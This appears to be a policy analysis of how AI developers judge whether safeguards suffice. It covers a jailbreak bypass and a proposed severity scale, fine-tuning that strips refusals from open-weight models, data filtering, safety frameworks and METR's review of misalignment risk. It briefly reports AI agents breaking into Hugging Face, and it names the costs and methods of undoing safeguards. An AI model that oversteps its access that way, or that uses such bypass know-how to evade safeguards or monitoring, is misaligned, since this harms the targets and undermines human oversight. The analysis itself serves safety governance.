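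If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, blocking it gave the public little extra protection and made the model less useful. The repair makes more sense as a response to the claim that no bypass exists. Herley said security measures accumulate in this way.

Here, though, Anthropic later relaxed some of its restrictions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring riskier work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also decided to let a successor, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code. With that model, the Amazon researchers would not have needed a bypass to get much of what they obtained in June. Paying customers evidently put pressure on AI companies that the people who wrote password rules never felt.

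The change also shows a weakness in counting bypasses. A developer can lower its count by blocking fewer requests, because a request that was never blocked can't count as a bypass. If governments recalled models over any bypass, companies would have a reason to remove the safety margin, and the next bypass would be more likely to give access to something dangerous.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed that developers and governments agree in advance on how serious a jailbreak is. It is developing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

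| Axis | Question | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
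| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the method? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The assessor may not lower that level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

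Because the levels rise exponentially, adding scores amounts to multiplying risks. If the risks were strictly multiplied, a zero on any axis would make the total risk zero. Anthropic applies that rule only to capability gain, which seems right, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra harm however many people use it. A jailbreak that nobody else knows about, by contrast, may later become public.

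Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would score CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

On this scale, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is correct. The assessor would not score the other three axes, even though Amazon's researchers found the method within days. If Sacks was right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's abilities, the capability gain would be high, and the CJS level probably would be too. Using the scale would not have settled the dispute, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one measurable quantity, the capability gain.

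### Who sets the baseline

That quantity is the difference between what the jailbroken model can do and what other tools can do, and the developer influences both measurements. It chooses the comparison models and how much effort to put into prompting them. The gain would look smaller if the developer prompted the weaker models carefully or the jailbroken one carelessly. Anthropic named the eight models that reproduced the exploit, so others can repeat the comparison, but its post did not include the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates.

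A moving baseline makes sense when a government is deciding whether to withdraw one model. If attackers can do the same thing with GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 hardly limits them, but it takes a great deal away from defenders.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools works badly as a test of adequacy for the whole industry. Suppose three companies sell models that people can easily jailbreak to do the same dangerous thing. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, each company can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak CJS-0. None of them has to fix anything, although the danger would fall if all three did. Anthropic avoids this problem when it judges whether a model has crossed its threshold for biological weapons, because it compares the model with the tools of 2023. Companies could score a jailbreak against both baselines, using the current one to decide how urgently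 to respond and the fixed one to track how much risk the industry has added in total.

Each party in June had too much at stake to choose the baseline alone. Anthropic was defending its product, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. It would be sensible for an outside body to publish a dated list of comparison models and test tasks before any dispute begins, including some tasks that only the strongest unprotected models can do. Developers could still score how easily a jailbreak works, since they would know most about that. If such a list had been in place on 12 June, testers could have run the Amazon technique on the hardest tasks and had an answer within days.

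## Open-weight models: arguing from missing capability instead of sufficient safeguards

Anthropic was able to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, retrain a classifier and bring the model back because the model ran only where Anthropic or its partners could switch it off. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own hardware. This lets outsiders study a model, adapt it and keep their data private. It also removes most of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on, because the developer cannot screen conversations or ban users when people run the model themselves.

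Attackers can also change the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to fit a batch of examples. Many attackers don't have to do this themselves, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

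The developer also cannot recall published weights. It can publish a safer version, but the old one stays on people's computers. The developer in the example safety case had a month to respond if its safeguards suddenly failed, whereas nobody can repair or restrict copies of published weights. An open-weight developer's main remaining argument is that the model could do little harm even if someone removed every safeguard.

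### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI relied on this argument in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Developers of other recent open models had estimated the risk by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the model as released. Before releasing the weights, they therefore tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could.

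Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles in which the solver must break into a small system.

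OpenAI's biology threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, which no benchmark measures directly. Wallace and colleagues instead used o3 for comparison. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the threshold, so a weaker model should be below it too.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
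| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
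| Attacks on simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and that its hacking ability was well below the threshold. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The margin in biology was thin. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as having crossed the same threshold, partly because its previous models, including o3, were already close to it. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3.

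### The claim that replaced adequacy

Let M be the published model and θ the capability threshold. Let F(B) be the set of everything an attacker with budget B can do to the model, including retraining it and connecting it to other tools. OpenAI did not need to claim that no attack gets past the safeguards, because it assumed that attackers would remove them. It claimed instead that

∀f ∈ F(B), capability of f(M) < θ.

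This is a claim that a capability is absent, so only a search through every method of eliciting it could prove the claim. Wallace and colleagues tried a handful of methods and acknowledge that they might have missed the model's full ability. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools and did not restore the material on dangerous weapons that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

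The biology search did uncover a hidden ability. On the written questions about biological attacks, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored above the experts' baseline of 20%. The hacking result is harder to interpret. Retraining produced no clear improvement, which could mean either that the model had little further ability to uncover or that the method was too weak to uncover it. A positive control would help distinguish these explanations. For example, OpenAI could deliberately suppress a model's known hacking ability, then apply the same training and see whether the ability returned.

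Many of the hacking failures also came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might reduce these failures without retraining. Repeated attempts also help, and a developer cannot limit them on a copy of the model it does not control. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They think this would deter someone trying to attack a live system undetected, but it may be feasible for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws.

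OpenAI asked outsiders to look for weaknesses in the method. METR (2025) reviewed it and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI's model card listed which it had and had not adopted. This is more than most developers do, but OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, although a patient attacker could take a year. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review.

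If the claim is true, it covers many models at once. In October 2025 OpenAI released new models fine-tuned from gpt-oss without repeating the worst-case tests, reasoning that the earlier result still applied because the fine-tuning had added no biological or hacking data. This follows if the original tests were good enough, since the new models are themselves fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, but any mistake in those tests now affects the conclusion about the new models too.

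### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to ensure that a model lacks a dangerous capability by removing the relevant documents from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. Their software searched for suspicious terms and, depending on the version, either discarded every document that contained at least two of them or, in the last stage of training, passed those documents to a classifier for a second check. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of all documents.

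For safety reasons, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test, but they did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. The comparison is convincing because they ran the same attacks on models protected by one of those methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. Circuit breaking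 seems to have hidden knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

The filtered models still performed well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage. This weakness may have limited effect in practice, because a person who can find the right passage could often use it without the model.

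The amount of retraining is also small in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At a rental price of $3 an hour per processor, each attack would cost roughly $100, a ten-thousandth of the smallest budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. Larger models cost more to retrain, but a serious attacker could easily afford to retrain for much longer.

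O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. Researchers spent more than $200,000 creating the study's harmless datasets and tests, and dangerous data might be even harder to compile. That obstacle may shrink as models improve. Wallace and colleagues had already used o3 to produce some of their biology training data.

OpenAI had also reduced the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, cutting several datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no real difference in biology. The reduction may have had little effect because a model can still learn a subject from half of the material on it.

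### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar with hacking on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this extra training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in two stages of the training and removed that material before the open release, while keeping general programming tasks.

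The company tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

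Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. More attempts could make up the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and would exceed the unfiltered version's score by the fifth attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more than five.

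O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Breaking into a program whose source code is available depends more on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. The 81% also applies to the model as released. An attacker could put security tasks back into the training, and the 90.5% is a rough guide to what that might achieve.

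The comparison with and without the removal is still valuable, and few developers publish one. But it cannot support a claim that the model lacks the capability, because the model breaks four in five of these programs. Its refusals also offer little protection, since FAR.AI got past them without retraining the model.

### Whether missing capability is easier to establish

A developer can measure a capability directly because it has the weights and can remove the refusals itself, so it does not have to guess which wording an attacker will try. It can also spend as much as the attacker would. OpenAI, for example, used its most effective training methods on gpt-oss, and few criminals could match those methods. But a red team cannot match the number of outsiders who will attack a closed model's safeguards after release.

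Retraining also tends to improve a model gradually, whereas a jailbreak can turn complete failure into complete success within an afternoon. Wallace and colleagues could plot scores against training time or the number of attempts and see where extra effort stopped helping. In biology, for example, scores did not improve when the model answered the same question repeatedly and its most common answer was used. A plateau well below the threshold is better evidence than a long run of failed jailbreaks because it gives the developer something like a safety margin.

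The argument's weakness is that the test happens once, while the copies last for years. Computing gets cheaper, and researchers keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If the cost of a given amount of retraining halves every year, an attack that costs $1 million at release will cost about $31,000 five years later. A claim that criminals with small budgets can't afford the attack may therefore be true at release and false years later. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests and add safeguards, but the developer of an open model can't change the copies people already have.

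An old model also becomes less attractive as better ones appear. Someone who wanted help with hacking in December 2026 would have little reason to spend a lot of money improving gpt-oss when Kimi K3.1 Pro was free to download. The permanence of a release matters most for a model close to the threshold, because cheaper retraining or better tools could push it over the threshold before a better model is public.

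On balance, it is easier to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that its safeguards are sufficient, but only if the model is well below the capability threshold. The argument from missing capability was fairly strong for gpt-oss in hacking and weaker in biology. It can't be made for Kimi K3.1 Pro in hacking. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues.

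### When similar models are already public

Developers of open models can also argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. If equally capable models are public, withholding one more prevents little harm. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little after publication. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without web search. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the competing models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the retrained gpt-oss added.

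As a description of one decision, the argument is sound. OpenAI could not have made DeepSeek R1 disappear by keeping gpt-oss private. The difficulty comes when every developer uses it in turn. Let b₀ be the score of the best open model today, and suppose that developers consider a release acceptable if it beats the current best by no more than δ. After n releases, the best open model can have a score as high as

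bₙ = b₀ + nδ.

If δ were four points, roughly the retrained gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, five releases could each pass the test and together raise the baseline by 20 points. Enough such releases could cross any fixed threshold. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The baseline has risen quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a test of long hacking operations, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of the test's tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later did too. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading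 US models.

Moonshot compares its model with closed ones instead. By Maier's account, it says that open models should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. That benefit is real, but closed models are a questionable baseline because they come with safeguards, and Moonshot's argument weakens as those safeguards improve. If the safeguards work, attackers cannot yet use the closed models' full hacking abilities, so even a slightly weaker open model gives them abilities they did not have.

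The AI Security Institute's later evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in June, but by November anyone could download a model that matched it on these three tests.

The institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. Governments and companies can use that time to fix software before attackers get equivalent tools. But a rule that only requires open models to stay a few months behind puts no limit on how dangerous they may become. A fixed threshold would limit the danger if developers set it before the comparison models reach it and apply it to the model after retraining.

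## How safety frameworks word the test of adequacy

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can improve its safeguards after release, but it must first decide whether they are good enough to release the model. Each company sets out its test for this in its safety framework. The wording has legal consequences in California, where SB-53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This gives developers a reason to word their commitments so that violations are hard to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI use separate documents to explain how they comply with the law, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its main framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

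### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, listed specific safeguards for more dangerous models and fixed the capability tests in advance. Before a model's general release, red-teamers had to search it intensively for dangerous behavior and fail to find any. The policy also set some numerical rules, such as requiring evaluators to devote 1% of computing power to elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the models they tested and the threshold.

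Such rules are easy to check, and Anthropic found that it had broken some of them. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, and in one field it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the numbers with more general requirements.

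The October 2024 version focused on results. Instead of listing particular safeguards, it required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously dangerous help, which was one of the seven criteria the company later applied to Claude Opus 4. Staff collected the evidence in reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. Anthropic's overall promise, still worded this way in May 2025, was to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Unlike a deadline, that standard has no exact point at which it is missed. The new version addressed what matters, but readers could no longer tell from the policy whether the company had complied.

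Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. Under the policy, if a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that jailbreaks are hard to use "reliably" and "sustainably", so a jailbreak that works only briefly would not refute that case.

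Anthropic recommends this test to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it regardless of what other developers do. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also expects to meet the recommended test, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

The promise about classifiers is much easier to check than the recommendation, because a red team can attack the old and new classifiers and compare the results. But attack methods have improved since 2025, as the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique showed, so a new classifier could be as robust as the original and still be inadequate.

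In two situations, Anthropic does promise to delay a model until it meets a higher standard. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make the strong argument before going ahead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their protections. Anthropic would have to rule out such a model emerging from other companies' unreleased work in the first case, and judge other companies' safety measures from outside in the second. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

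### Why Anthropic changed its promise

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level even if other companies did nothing. If it paused while they continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models would need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid.

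The old policy was becoming harder to apply on the capability side too. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The company added that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

GovAI replied that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. It welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also feared that other companies would use the change to excuse weakening their own promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as the policy, an Anthropic employee expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. The employee pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the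 policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises.

The collective action problem is a reason to release a model despite inadequate safeguards, but it has no bearing on whether the safeguards are adequate. The new policy keeps the decision to release reasonably separate from the judgment of adequacy, because Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution to the risk small. Under the old policy, a company in that position would have been tempted to declare its safeguards adequate.

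### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI previously judged safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model could pass by refusing the test questions, even if a simple jailbreak would have got the answers.

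In the second version, OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to harm with at least one of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its examples of evidence include how often red teams succeed with given resources, how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak, and how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection. OpenAI also sets a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems fair, since two people who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about whether it was sufficient.

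Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) counts safeguards as adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". Google DeepMind does not define "acceptable" and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It requires a safety case if the model has reached one of its critical capability levels.

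| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer should show | Small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The added likelihood of harm is acceptable |
| Main evidence | Red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, collected in a risk report | Tests of each safeguard, collected in a safeguards report | Tests, threat models, past misuse and comparison with other companies' models |
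| Who assesses it | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and sometimes outsiders | A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |

In all three cases, the company that wants to release the model decides whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can decide without it. Google DeepMind does not identify its "governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

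### Acting on doubt

OpenAI regards any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may get out of a model. A company that takes this seriously has to act before it has proof, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in hacking. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

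As a precaution, OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some of these measures were also a response to its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 1 September, more than three weeks after it began acting on its doubts, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold.

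For models at the Critical level, OpenAI had written in its framework only that it would halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it was still promising an update.

Google DeepMind includes uncertainty in its threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that level when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can similarly depend on a forecast, because it counts as crossed if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and July 2026 and says it has proved difficult to define.

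Applying safeguards because a capability can't be ruled out works best when someone later determines whether the model has it, as OpenAI did with Astra. If evaluators can never again rule out the capability, every new model triggers the safeguards and the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another. The argument that a model is safe then depends entirely on the safeguards.

### Activities, acceptable risk and layers

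A framework can require activities, which are much easier to verify than results. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review that it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could find that a risk report came out late, but whether the report was correct would be outside the review's scope.

All three companies also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that their defences are perfect, as Clymer and colleagues did in the example safety case. This makes the adequacy claim possible to support, but the company then has to estimate a risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that developers mostly define their thresholds by capability because risk is currently hard to estimate, partly because there is little historical data and AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Yet the same companies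 judge their safeguards by the risk that remains, so they rely on the kind of estimate they avoid when deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

Layered safeguards reduce the dependence on any one measure. Anthropic was planning them in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers from sandboxes during research to blocking and monitoring after release. Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently, and that may become harder. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If closely related models answer questions, screen the answers and review the logs, one shared blind spot could affect all three layers.

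### Testing again after release

A company can also accept that its first judgment may be wrong and promise to keep checking. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessment in response to incidents.

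These provisions mainly require reassessment. None of the three frameworks sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, or for restricting the model until the fix is ready. In the example safety case, the developer had to respond within a month, and the argument for safety depended on that deadline.

OpenAI adopted a firmer rule for its own research in August 2026. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and nobody has to show in advance that the safeguards are adequate. However, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Applying such a rule to a public product would be harder, because a false alarm could cut off millions of users.

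### What would justify removing a safeguard

A new bypass is a good reason to add a safeguard, but by Herley's reasoning no observation can show that an existing safeguard is unnecessary. All three companies nevertheless have clauses that let them accept weaker protection.

| Company | Grounds for accepting weaker protection | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models add relatively little to risks that other companies' models already pose | It must compare itself with competitors and describe the benefits and its efforts to promote regulation; if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve |
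| OpenAI | Another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It must confirm this rigorously, not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind | Other public models are as capable and less well protected, or past misuse is rare | Its usual internal review |

Most of these clauses depend on what competitors do. They would let a company remove an effective safeguard because a competitor's model has made it less useful, but they do not help the company identify ineffective ones.

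Google DeepMind's reference to past misuse is an exception, but records of misuse are hard to interpret. If few people try to misuse a well-protected model, the protection may have deterred them. The company could learn more from a period without the safeguard, or from similar models that lack it.

Another clause in Anthropic's policy comes closer to a rule for removing safeguards. After describing its safeguards in a risk report, Anthropic must either keep them as described or report noteworthy changes, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. To remove a safeguard, the company therefore has to show only that the system is about as safe without it. This is still a negative claim, but a much narrower one than the claim that the safeguards are adequate.

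The rule of three shows how much evidence that would take. Suppose a company wants to stop monitoring conversations because its classifiers seem to catch everything. It needs to test the monitoring on attacks that get past the classifiers. If the monitoring catches none of 300 such attacks, the company can be 95% confident that monitoring would catch fewer than 1% of similar ones. With only ten attacks, the limit is about 26%. The better the classifiers, the fewer of these attacks anyone can find, so it is hardest to justify simplifying the strongest systems. Even a sample of 300 attacks would cover only known methods.

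Companies have removed requirements more often by rewriting their frameworks than by running such tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter standard, Anthropic stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from many people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. Outsiders can examine that reasoning, though the timing is a reason for suspicion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. These changes may have been sensible, but the companies justified them with arguments about which threats matter, without measuring what the requirements had achieved.

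### What METR's review found

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgement, but the frameworks mostly let the company decide whether to invite them. OpenAI arranges outside tests of its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants them and good testers are available. Google DeepMind may involve outsiders where it considers this appropriate.

Anthropic's more detailed rules require a full external review if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers see almost all of the report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have 30 days to comment publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can also request a review itself.

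METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's interests. The section did not cover misuse by outsiders. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

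METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its case for it, a difference that a pass or fail verdict would have hidden. The difference matters because an argument that relies on models' limited capability stops holding as models improve. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The main support for METR's best guess may therefore not last long.

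Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer is 70% sure the risk is low. Suppose also that a reviewer would agree 90% of the time if it were low and 60% of the time if it were high. The reviewer's agreement then raises the observer's confidence only to 78%:

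0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 78%.

An unfavourable review does not stop a release either. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead despite a reviewer's objections, although they would have to do so in public.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders closer access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes its pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under agreed rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This should help with the problem of withheld evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

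### Who has to prove what

Some critics think the frameworks put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five frameworks from early 2025 or before. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They show how often the companies present their own assessments as facts. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose".

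Anthropic's policy at the time also required a compelling case that the threats Anthropic had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. But the same document left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including a figure for dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt.

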